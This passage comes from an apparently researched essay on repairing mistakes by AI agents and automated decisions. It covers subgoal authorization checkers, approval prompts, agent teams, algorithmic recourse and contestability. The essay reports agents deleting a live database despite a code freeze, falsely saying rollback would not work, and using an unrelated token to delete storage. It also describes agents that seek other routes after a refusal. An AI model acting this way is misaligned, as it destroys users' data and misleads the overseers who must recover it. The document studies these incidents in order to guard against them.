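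|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation (how the agent reaches its tools) | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoint placement | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Three rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one document. Many documents mentioned human review or rollback without explaining when the review happened or which effects someone could undo. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, and asking the same model again did not automatically count as independent validation. The only clear account of contestability came from general work on contestable AI rather than a description of a working agent.

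The audit measures only what people publish. An airline may have an excellent complaints desk that no paper about its agent mentions, and a researcher writing about tool use has little reason to describe appeals. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents rich in technical detail, and one person did the main coding without a completed check by a second. Their counts show that an outsider would struggle to learn from documents like these whether an agent has a way to repair mistakes, but they cannot show how many agents lack one.

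### Rules that decide whether a call runs

Ordinary software can decide what an agent is allowed to do, which keeps permission separate from the model's judgement. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe 13 ways to combine language models with executable rules. In "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", the model proposes an action, and the rules allow it, refuse it with a reason or narrow it. A rule could narrow the airline agent's call to the customer's own seat. The model's text could not change that rule, even if it contained a persuasive argument for moving both travellers.

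Handschuh and colleagues also insist on distinguishing between a failed call, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgement and an unknown fact, which need different responses. For example, the airline can retry a failed call but may need to ask the customer what an ambiguous request meant.

Rules that are applied to one call at a time can still miss a forbidden sequence. Suppose the airline lets its agent refund a ticket, take a payment and issue a ticket. The agent refunds the Friday ticket, but the payment for Sunday fails. The agent then sets a new subgoal, "get the customer a seat on Sunday", and issues the ticket without payment. Every call is permitted, but the customer has both her refund and a Sunday seat she hasn't paid for.

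### Authorising an agent's own subgoals

In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose checking each new subgoal before the agent can act on it. The person or organisation in charge first approves a structured description of the task, which covers the permitted sequences of calls, the records the agent may touch, the outcomes it must avoid and the conditions for finishing. The agent must then describe each subgoal in the same form, and a checker outside the model compares that description with the approved one.

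Let L be the set of call sequences the task permits, including unfinished ones, and t the calls the agent has already made. The sequences that may still follow are written t⁻¹L. If K_new and K_parent are the sequences that the new subgoal and the goal above it could produce, the checker requires

K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ t⁻¹L.

In the airline example, L contains the sequence refund, payment, ticket. After the refund, t⁻¹L contains payment followed by ticket, but not ticket alone. The checker therefore denies the new subgoal before the agent can issue anything. It also checks whether completing the subgoal would count towards the original task, which would catch an agent that replaced "she has paid for a seat" with "she has a seat".

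The checker can return four verdicts. *Allow* activates the subgoal and *Deny* blocks it. *Reauthorize* means the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the last check, and *Indeterminate* means the checker cannot establish whether the subgoal is safe. The harness checks each call again just before the call runs. It reserves one exact call, and the reservation lapses if the policy or the facts change before that call runs.

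An *Indeterminate* verdict blocks the action, just as a denial does. Suppose the payment system doesn't respond, so the checker cannot tell whether the customer has paid. Nothing shows that issuing the ticket would break the rules, but the airline permits it only after payment, which the checker can't confirm. If an *Indeterminate* verdict allowed the action, anyone who could make the payment lookup fail could get a free ticket.

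Blocking can also do harm, because a customer who has paid may miss her flight while she waits. Zhu and Wang accept that incomplete evidence can halt an agent. The airline can reduce the delay by looking up the missing fact or asking an authorized employee to decide.

The scheme was tested on 48 pairs of cases. In each pair, one agent stayed within its task and the other went beyond it. The full scheme let all 48 legitimate cases finish. The table compares how four kinds of check handled the other 48.

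| Check | Blocked | Reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted calls | 4 | 33 |
| Check of the final result | 4 | 33 |
| Check of the whole call sequence | 37 | 0 |
| Full scheme | 48 | 0 |

Checking the final result detected all 33 forbidden states, but only after the damage was done. The sequence check missed 11 cases that broke other limits. Five of these used resources outside the task, five relied on out-of-date approvals, and one combined subgoals without the required evidence. Checking a subgoal took a median of 84 microseconds on a single computer, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for tasks of this size.

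Zhu and Wang wrote the cases in the same structured language as the checker, and the 48 pairs contain only 25 distinct structures. The perfect score shows that the program applied its rules correctly to these cases, but not how often real agents exceed their tasks or whether an airline could turn a customer's vague request into a correct description of the task. The safety proof also assumes that the agent can make changes only through the checker.

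### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an AI agent from Replit, whose service builds and runs software. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code freeze", when nobody should change live systems, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

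The instructions were text for the model to follow, and they evidently left the agent able to delete the database. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but that statement is also model output and is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback would not work, but he later recovered the data himself. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already described a rollback that covered database changes. According to the AI Incident Database, the false statement delayed recovery. A user in Lemkin's position needs to check the backup system itself to learn what can be recovered, because the agent may be wrong.

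Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. If the separation works, it protects live data even from an agent that ignores its instructions.

A similar deletion hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted by The Daily WTF, says the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting storage volumes. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews (2026).

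Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explaining that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through its programming interface took effect at once. The deletion also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Crane said at first that the latest recoverable backup was three months old, as Information Age reported, but Railway later restored all the data. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

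A token limited to web domains would have prevented this deletion, and the delay would have let PocketOS undo it. A checker like Zhu and Wang's would have helped only if the agent had to go through it to reach Railway, and the token on the computer would have let the agent bypass it.

### What can be undone

Actions fall into three broad classes:

| Class | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent puts the wrong flight in a basket | Restore the earlier state |
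| Compensable | The agent cancels a ticket and someone else buys the seat | Take a second action, such as buying the customer another seat |
| Irreversible | The agent sends a passenger's passport details to a stranger | Limit further harm |

Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on how developers build the system. Railway users could undo a volume deletion for 48 hours if they made it from the dashboard, but not if they deleted the same volume through the API. Abdelwahab advises keeping the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible".

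A staged commit prepares a change without applying it. Railway's dashboard, for example, collects changes to a project and shows the differences, and nothing takes effect until the user deploys them. A timed delay also holds a change back, but the change goes ahead unless someone stops it.

A snapshot is a copy of a system's data at one moment. To recover, an operator replaces the damaged data with the copy. If an airline takes a snapshot at 9:00 and its agent deletes the bookings at 15:00, restoring the snapshot loses the bookings made in those six hours unless another record contains them. The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete the snapshot.

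When an action involves several systems, developers can write a compensating transaction for each step, an operation that offsets the step if a later one fails. For the flight change, the agent could reserve the Sunday seat, charge the fee and then release the Friday seat. If the charge fails, the software cancels the Sunday reservation, and the customer still has her original flight. The order of the steps affects how easily a failure can be repaired, because if the agent released the Friday seat first, someone else might buy it before the agent could get it back.

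Restoring a snapshot reverses changes only to the storage it copied, so it cannot recall an email that an agent has sent. Suppose an airline's agent puts a wrong fare in a price list and emails it to 500 customers. The airline can restore the price list in seconds, but the 500 messages are on other companies' mail servers, and some customers may have booked hotels. The airline can send a correction and honour the fare, which compensates customers but does not undo what happened. Holding the emails until someone had checked the list would have been cheaper.

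### Where checkpoints should go

Asking for approval before every call does not reliably prevent such mistakes, because people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading the prompts.

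Hyrax reports that testers in Anthropic's tests blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall during the session.

In August 2026, Anthropic made this automated review the default on several plans. The company has a commercial interest in the change, which lets its agents work longer without interruption. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, so an office that relies on it still needs narrow credentials and a way to recover.

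Approval prompts may also give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear (some reports had both problems). For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains.

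Users can also approve a plan instead of each command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans give users more information than the usual prompt, which shows a raw command on a single line. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which Hyrax takes as a sign that they read plans carefully. Some users may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the figure does not show that they catch more dangerous actions.

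A plan also goes out of date when the agent changes course. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. Agents also look for another route when a user refuses a request. A refusal should therefore cover the effect, such as deleting a volume, not just one command that would cause it. Zhu and Wang's scheme could complement plan approval by sending the user a new request only when a subgoal goes beyond the approved task.

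Shi and DiFranzo recommend grouping low-risk steps and pausing before the first change with serious consequences. The harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review they want beforehand. The airline's agent could compare 40 flights without a prompt, then stop once before giving up any Friday seat. The prompt would show the new flight, the names of everyone affected, the fee and whether they could get their old seats back. Shi and DiFranzo leave to future experiments the question of whether better-placed prompts help people catch more errors.

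### Responsibility in teams of agents

When several agents share a task, each may do its own part and leave the overall result to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing single agents with teams of nine agents running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which of 100 intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

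The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost below about $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Since 28 patients had sepsis, even a perfect program would have had to treat 27 of them to meet the first goal, for an average of $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and 35 or 36 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. It was 5 points or less for the two weakest models.

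Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, discover that it missed patients, or fix the problem once they had seen it. Across all five models, the average difference fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. This is a statistical association based on another model's reading of the transcripts, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed each behaviour separately would be.

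They also tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did giving them a group chat or telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. With both in place, the teams did as well as single agents on the sepsis task.

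The pattern was less clear when agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. An organisation cannot assume that a team of agents that behaves well on one task will behave well on another. Nobody has repeated these tests with other companies' models.

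The PocketOS agent went beyond its task, while many of the coders kept so strictly to theirs that they left a dangerous program unrepaired. Giving every agent wider access would make the first problem worse. Asking coders to report safety concerns to the manager did not close the gap on the sepsis task either, perhaps because agents that never test the whole program have few concerns to report. An airline that used separate agents for bookings, payments and refunds could make one of them responsible for checking the complete change and give it the authority to stop the change before the customer's colleague lost his seat.

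## What a person could change to get a different decision

If an airline's agent moves the wrong passenger, the airline can put him back on his original flight. When a bank refuses a loan under a sound rule, there is no mistake to reverse, but the applicant may still want to know how to get approved next time. Computer scientists call this kind of advice algorithmic recourse and usually treat it as an optimisation problem. They look for the easiest feasible change to a person's features (the facts about her that the model uses) that would turn a refusal into an approval.

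Suppose a bank scores applicants with this formula and approves everyone who scores at least 1.2:

score = 0.04 × annual income in thousands of pounds − 0.8 × missed payments

An applicant who earns £40,000 and has one missed payment scores 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, so she needs another 0.4. She can earn £10,000 more, or she can pay what she owes, if the bank then removes the missed payment from her record.

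### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that organisations give people counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In one example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it with an income of £45,000. The bank can find that figure by trying different inputs, so it does not have to reveal or even understand how the model works. Wachter and colleagues prefer small changes, but suggest that several different counterfactuals will often help more than the single smallest one.

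They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to change. One explanation may not do all three. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of his age. He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, which explains the refusal but gives him nothing he can change. He would also have got it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. He may be able to act on that explanation, but it hides the main reason for the refusal.

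### Ruling out impossible changes

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, worked out how to restrict the advice to things a person can change. Their method covers linear models, which add up weighted features as the bank's formula does. It solves this problem:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the person's features, a is the set of changes, f is the model, +1 means approval, and A(x) is the set of changes that are feasible for her. The set A(x) excludes impossible changes, such as getting younger, losing a PhD or having a fractional number of credit cards. The cost can reflect how far a change would move her within the population, for example from the 40th percentile of income to the 60th.

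The software lists alternative changes, any one of which would reverse the decision. Ustun and colleagues suggest that American lenders include this list in the notice they must already send when they refuse credit.

The method can also prove that no feasible change exists. Suppose the applicant could earn at most £48,000 and the bank never removes a missed payment. Her best possible score is then 1.92 − 0.8 = 1.12, so the bank will refuse her for as long as it uses this formula, even if she knows every weight in it. A bank could run this calculation for all its applicants before adopting a formula to find out how many would have no way to qualify.

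### Changing a feature and taking an action

People change their income through actions such as finding a better job, and one action can change several features at once. In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera therefore recast recourse as a choice of actions. Their approach needs a causal model, a set of equations that describes how each feature depends on the others.

Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, write the result of an action A as x^CF = F_A(F⁻¹(x)). The calculation has three steps:

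1. F⁻¹ works backwards from the applicant's features to whatever is particular to her, such as being a careful saver.
2. The action replaces the equation for the feature she acts on with its new value.
3. F_A recalculates everything that depends on that feature.

The method then looks for the cheapest feasible action whose result the model would approve.

Suppose the bank also adds 0.05 to the score for every £1,000 of savings. The applicant has no savings but would save a fifth of any pay rise before she reapplied. If she earns £8,000 more, the extra income adds 0.32 and her new savings of £1,600 add 0.08, which together give her the 0.4 she needs. If the bank calculated the raise as though income and savings were unrelated, it would tell her to earn £10,000 more.

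Advice that ignores side effects can also fail. Suppose that, instead of rewarding savings, the bank deducts 0.1 from the score of anyone who has been in their job for less than a year. If the applicant changes jobs to earn the extra £10,000, she scores 2.0 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.1, and the bank refuses her again.

Budde and colleagues also tested what happens when people can act on only some features, using simulated loan applicants who could in principle change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. When everyone could act on all four, an exhaustive search found a valid and realistic route to approval for 95.9%. This fell to 53.9% when each person could act on only two features, chosen at random, and to 22% with only one. A faster method found a route for 83.6% of people who could act on only one feature, but only about a quarter of the resulting profiles were realistic. Real borrowers'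 limits are not random, so these percentages may not apply to them. Still, a bank that assumes everyone can change all these features will overestimate how many people its advice can help.

Another option is to start from a list of actions. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) generates "high-level" counterfactuals, which recommend actions instead of new values for each feature. They led to more improvement and more changed features than the usual counterfactuals. For the loan applicant, the advice might be to complete a debt repayment plan, which is easier to follow than a target for each number on her form.

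An action can also raise a score without making the person more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts. If many people do this, the score predicts repayment less well, the lender retrains its model, and the old advice stops working. Avasarala and colleagues therefore model how each action affects both the features and the true outcome, and look for a model that stays the same when the lender retrains it on people who have followed the advice it produced.

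Repeated retraining did not always produce such a model. On simulated loan data, retraining settled quickly when people responded weakly to advice but did not settle when they responded strongly, although adjusting the model in small steps made steady progress. On data about credit card clients in Taiwan, retraining settled at every response strength tested. In both datasets, models that allowed for people's responses predicted better than one that ignored them. The researchers estimated the strength of each causal link from data but assumed they knew which features affect which others, and a bank may not know that.

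### When the threshold rises before she returns

Earning another £10,000 may take the applicant a year or more. Suppose the bank raises its threshold to 1.4 in the meantime.

| What she did | Her new score | Threshold of 1.2 | Threshold of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned £10,000 more | 1.2 | Approved | Refused |
| Cleared the missed payment | 1.6 | Approved | Approved |

The first route fails because it took her exactly to the old threshold. The change that takes the least effort usually does no more than reach the threshold, since going further takes extra effort. She would have needed to earn £15,000 more to be safe.

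The advice can raise the threshold when the number of loans is limited. Suppose 100 people apply for 40 loans, and 30 of those refused then improve just enough to reach the old threshold. If all 100 apply again, the original 40 still score at least as high as those 30, so the bank can give all the loans to the same 40 people.

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated applicants who could act on advice after a refusal and try again. They began with 100 applicants and approved the top ten in each of 50 rounds. Approved applicants left, and 8 to 12 new ones arrived each round. The researchers ran each version 20 times and measured reliability as the percentage approved among people who reached the previous threshold after a refusal. If 30 people reached it and six were approved, reliability would be 20%.

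The threshold rarely stayed stable in the simulation. In one version, people either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. When about half or more of them followed it and about nine or more newcomers arrived each round, the advice's reliability fell close to zero. In other versions the threshold fell, so the advice worked but people had done more than they needed to. The applicants had only two randomly generated features, so the simulation shows how competition can make advice fail, but not how often banks' advice fails.

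In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) tested advice that accounts for the competition created when people follow it. He kept the scoring model fixed but reset the threshold after people had acted, to keep the share of applicants approved the same. Across four real datasets and two synthetic ones, advice aimed at the old threshold took effort to follow but barely improved people's chances compared with doing nothing. Higher targets worked better but required more effort. When Jabbari raised the limit on how much each person could change in Californian income data, the share of refused applicants who later got approved rose from 9.6% to 51.4%, but the average effort rose about twentyfold. Giving everyone the same target achieved about the same approval rate with little more than half that effort.

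Because the number of approvals is fixed, each refused applicant who succeeds takes a place from someone else. The benefits can also be uneven. In a test on another income dataset, Jabbari's method gave advice to 84% of the eligible men but only 67% of the eligible women, and the men's approval rate rose by about twice as much as the women's. The method minimised total effort and maximised approvals without requiring equal treatment.

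Ceccon and Radanović (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, design advice to stay valid for a set period, so that people have time to act on it. A bank could do something similar by promising to apply the 1.2 threshold to this applicant for a year. The bank would then bear the risk of a change she could neither predict nor control, though if it could make only a fixed number of loans, it might have to refuse someone else.

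### What the advice does to the lender's accuracy

Good advice for one applicant can make a lender's decisions less accurate overall. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) prove that this happens under fairly general conditions, even when people who follow the advice become more likely to repay.

In the paper's main example, half of all applicants would repay a loan. The lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. This is the most accurate rule possible, and it gets about 12% of decisions wrong (reported in the paper as 0.1, after rounding). Every refused applicant then makes the smallest change that gets them approved. The table gives the results per 1,000 applicants.

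| | Before the advice | They follow it and become more likely to repay | They follow it but are no more likely to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, but would have repaid | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Approved, but default | 62 | 312 | 500 |
| Wrong decisions | 124 (12%) | 312 (31%) | 500 (50%) |

In the middle column, the 500 people the lender first refused all move to the threshold, where each has a 50% chance of repaying. The lender approves them all, and 250 default. Before the advice, the lender was fairly sure most of them would default, and it was usually right.

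The 500 applicants in the middle column are still better off in one respect, because 250 of them would repay instead of 62. The result also depends on where the lender sets its threshold. A default usually costs a bank much more than a good loan earns, so a real bank may refuse people who would probably repay. If people at its threshold had a 95% chance of repaying, only about 25 of 500 applicants who moved there would default. The theorem does not apply to this bank, and advice could make its decisions more accurate.

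On census data, Fokkema and colleagues also tested ten kinds of model with three methods of generating advice. Average error rose in 28 of the 30 combinations. With logistic regression, a standard linear method, and advice of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed, it rose from 21% to 30%. With one tree-based model, it fell from 15% to 5%. Nobody had acted on the advice, so the researchers used another model to estimate the results if people had. On a credit dataset, errors seemed to fall, but the estimates were too uncertain to confirm this.

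A bank that expects people to follow its advice has a reason to raise the threshold in advance. If everyone could add 0.4 to their score, the bank could require 1.6 instead of 1.2. It would approve the same people as before, but an applicant who already scored 1.2 would first have to earn £10,000 more. The bank would gain a safer borrower if the extra income made her more likely to repay, but otherwise she would have done the work for nothing.

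Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse in its current form is not reliably beneficial and needs rethinking. A later summary, *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* (Fokkema, 2023), adds that counterfactuals can still help people understand a model when nobody needs to act on them.

### Why people should have recourse

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and the philosopher Mark Alfano argue that people need recourse in order to plan their lives. Alfano (2023) explains in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* that there is little point in saving for a deposit on a house if banks may refuse you a mortgage for reasons you cannot discover. Long-term plans depend on other people's decisions, so people must be able to trust institutions to behave in ways they can understand and respond to.

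Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call recourse a modally robust good, meaning that it benefits people across many possible circumstances, not just the one that occurs. Someone who is never refused still benefits from knowing she could recover from a refusal, because she can start a risky plan with more confidence. They think this matters most to people in precarious situations, such as many of Robodebt's victims. An office must therefore offer at least one path that a person could reasonably be expected to follow.

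What someone can reasonably do depends on their circumstances. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe an earlier proposal by Sullivan and Verreault-Julien to judge this by the capability approach, an ethical theory associated with Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. It asks what people are actually able to do and be, beyond what the rules allow. For example, a single parent may be allowed to take an evening job, but if she has nobody to look after her children, a bank would be wrong to count that job as a feasible way to get a different decision.

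The case for giving people a way to recover from a refusal is strong, but the case for the advice that current methods produce is weaker. If a bank may raise its threshold before a refused applicant reapplies, giving her a precise target can make her planning worse, because she may reorganise her life to meet it when the bank never promised to approve her if she did.

### When the decision was wrong

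Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that recourse advice assumes the model is fair and reliable. They compare it to a landlord's advice after a fire spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer used illegal, flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along their walls and had installed several fountain walls. The tenants could follow this advice in their next flat, but it would distract them from the developer's fault.

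The benefits claimant who supposedly owes £600 could get equally absurd advice. If the mismatch arose because her employer entered someone else's pay under her name, she could be told to declare that wrong figure as her income to avoid another flag. The optimisation searches for changes she could make without checking whether the payroll record is correct.

Alfano's definition of recourse partly avoids this objection because it includes getting a decision reversed by correcting the record. He also puts recourse second, after making decisions accurate and refusing to use algorithms that are not good enough. But the formulas above cannot find an error in a file, because they take its contents as given. An office that wants to offer recourse in Alfano's sense needs someone to check whether the record is true before anyone advises the claimant to change.

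### Who has to do the work

Even when the model is accurate, recourse advice puts the work on the person who was refused. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that this is sometimes right, as when a borrower can afford her repayments but keeps missing them. It is less reasonable when a borrower's low income reflects discrimination or a lack of jobs, which she cannot fix alone. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, quoted by Budde and colleagues, also worry that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often but have the least time, money and energy to pursue it.

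Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would prioritize explanations that help people understand a decision over advice on how to reverse it. A bank could do both by telling the 65-year-old that his age counted most against him and that less debt and a higher income would get him approved. The advice would then no longer hide the reason, but he would still have to make all the changes himself. The bank could also look for changes of its own, such as offering a smaller loan or adopting a rule that missed payments no longer count after two years. If the applicant who earns £40,000 had missed her payment three years ago, that rule would raise her score to 1.6 without any effort from her.

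### Whether the goal is worth pursuing

Ji objects that recourse usually helps people reach a goal that an institution has already fixed, such as credit, a job or a university place. He wants to ask first how that goal came to seem desirable, and whether the person had a real chance to question or revise it. In his example, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree leads to. Advice on getting into the course would not help her decide whether to take it.

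The objection is weaker when someone needs a loan to repair a leaking roof, since she had that goal before she encountered the bank's model. It is stronger when reaching the target takes years or closes off other options. Ji calls for "counterfactual reparation", under which institutions acknowledge and repair the alternatives people lose when an AI-mediated path fails. Suppose the loan applicant gave up a training course to work the extra hours that brought her income to £50,000, and then learned that the threshold had risen to 1.4. On Ji's view, the bank would owe her more than a new target of £55,000.

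## Contesting a decision already made

Advice on meeting a target doesn't help someone an office has judged wrongly. Suppose the claimant's benefit falls by 50p for every pound she earns. She correctly declared £900 for March, but the payroll record shows £2,100 because her employer entered a colleague's £1,200 under her name, so the office sends her a notice demanding £600. To get the demand withdrawn, she has to learn enough about it to show that something went wrong.

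### What contestability means

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that an organisation revoke its decision. "Revoke" includes reviewing, correcting or rerunning the decision. They distinguish this from two other purposes an explanation can have:

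| Purpose | What it concerns | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Whether anyone should use the system at all | The office shows that its model is reliable and fair overall |
| Recourse, in the narrow sense | A future decision | The office tells the claimant what she could change |
| Contestability | A past decision | The claimant shows that this demand may be wrong |

A model can be reliable overall and still be wrong about a particular person. Someone who contests a decision, unlike someone who accepts it and asks for recourse, may cost the deciding office money or expose it to liability. The office therefore has a reason to withhold what that person needs to contest the decision.

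Her information has to be stronger to reverse the decision (an overturn standard) than to start a review (a triggering standard). A payslip for £900 should trigger a review, but the office may want the employer to confirm the mix-up before it cancels the debt. Huang and Grote adopt the triggering standard, which they describe as a serious possibility of error. That possibility need not be large. On the costs assumed earlier, a mistaken demand does £900 of harm and a review costs £30, so a review that reliably catches mistakes is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above about 3%.

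Other definitions are much broader. Alfrink and colleagues (2023), quoted by Huang and Grote, define contestability as protection against "fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate, and unjust" decision-making through the possibility of human intervention. Under that definition, the claimant could also challenge the office's use of the model. Huang and Grote prefer to separate challenges to a decision from challenges to the model's use because they require different information. Robodebt shows the risk of looking only at individual cases, since hundreds of thousands of people could each have contested a debt while the averaging rule behind all the debts stayed in use.

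### Which errors a counterfactual would expose

At least two counterfactuals are true of the claimant's notice: she would owe nothing if the payroll record had shown £900, or if she had declared £2,100. She can learn that the record is wrong only from the first.

Huang and Grote give a similar example of a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. If the bank tells her the ratio she needed, she can work out that she already meets it, but nothing ensures that the bank will choose that counterfactual. They recommend asking people to check their records. For the claimant, including "March pay: £2,100" in the notice would be enough.

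Checking the record does not expose a faulty calculation. Suppose people may earn £500 a fortnight without owing anything, but the software divides annual pay by 24 fortnights instead of 26. It will bill people with steady earnings above £12,000 a year instead of £13,000. Someone who earned £12,500 could get an accurate counterfactual explanation, that the software would not have billed her if she had earned £12,000, and still miss the mistake. She could spot it only if she knew the £500 rule and did the arithmetic herself.

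Counterfactuals are better suited to exposing discrimination than other types of error. A counterfactual such as "You would have got an interview if you had been white" may be sufficient grounds for a challenge, but often the person needs more evidence. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs and was rejected after taking personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that his illness lowered his score and had little bearing on the work.

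There may also be too many counterfactuals to check. A hiring model might reject an applicant if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Three such yes-or-no features give seven combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023. If the model has no field for race but uses postcodes as a stand-in, a tester can't change race directly.

A generally accurate model can also apply a pattern to someone it doesn't fit. In Huang and Grote's example, a model predicts that a vegan will suffer from chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets often lack iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual "you would be at low risk if you were not vegan" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply to him.

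Huang and Grote discuss bad proxies, such as health costs, which may be a poor measure of health needs, under justification because they affect everyone. At the benefits office, a payroll mismatch is the proxy for an overpayment. The claimant could learn from a counterfactual that she would not have been flagged without the mismatch, but not that 73% of flags are wrong. She could use the 73% figure to ask for a review, because Huang and Grote's definition covers any useful information, including a model's uncertainty.

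### Letting people test their own counterfactuals

An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones. Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to test a limited number of their own on the model. Behm could have tested a higher personality score and then a different race. The claimant could replace £2,100 with £900 and see the debt disappear. Because many people would not know what to test, Huang and Grote would also provide caseworkers who know the model, the subject and earlier disputes.

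They limit the number of tests because the answers can reveal the model or private information about other people. Suppose an applicant wants to work out how the bank in the earlier example weighs income against missed payments. If she knows that the income cut-off is a multiple of £1,000 between £1,000 and £64,000, she can find it in six tests by halving the range each time. Six tests show that the cut-off is £30,000 with no missed payments, and six more show that it is £50,000 with one, so a missed payment counts as much as £20,000 of income. Three applicants could get around a limit of five tests per person by pooling their results.

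People could then manipulate the features that matter most, and Huang and Grote worry that the already privileged would find this easiest. The risk is smaller for a benefit debt, because the office has little reason to keep that calculation secret. It could let claimants test the debt formula freely while limiting access to the model that selects claims for review.

### Evidence strong enough to overturn a decision

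Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, look for evidence that should make an organisation reverse a decision by its own principles. They compare the decision it actually made with two kinds of correct decision:

| Decision | Definition | When the benefits office demands money |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | d*(i) = y | When it really overpaid claimant i |
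| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | When her true circumstances make an overpayment more than 60% likely |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | When the model, using the office's records, estimates more than 60% |

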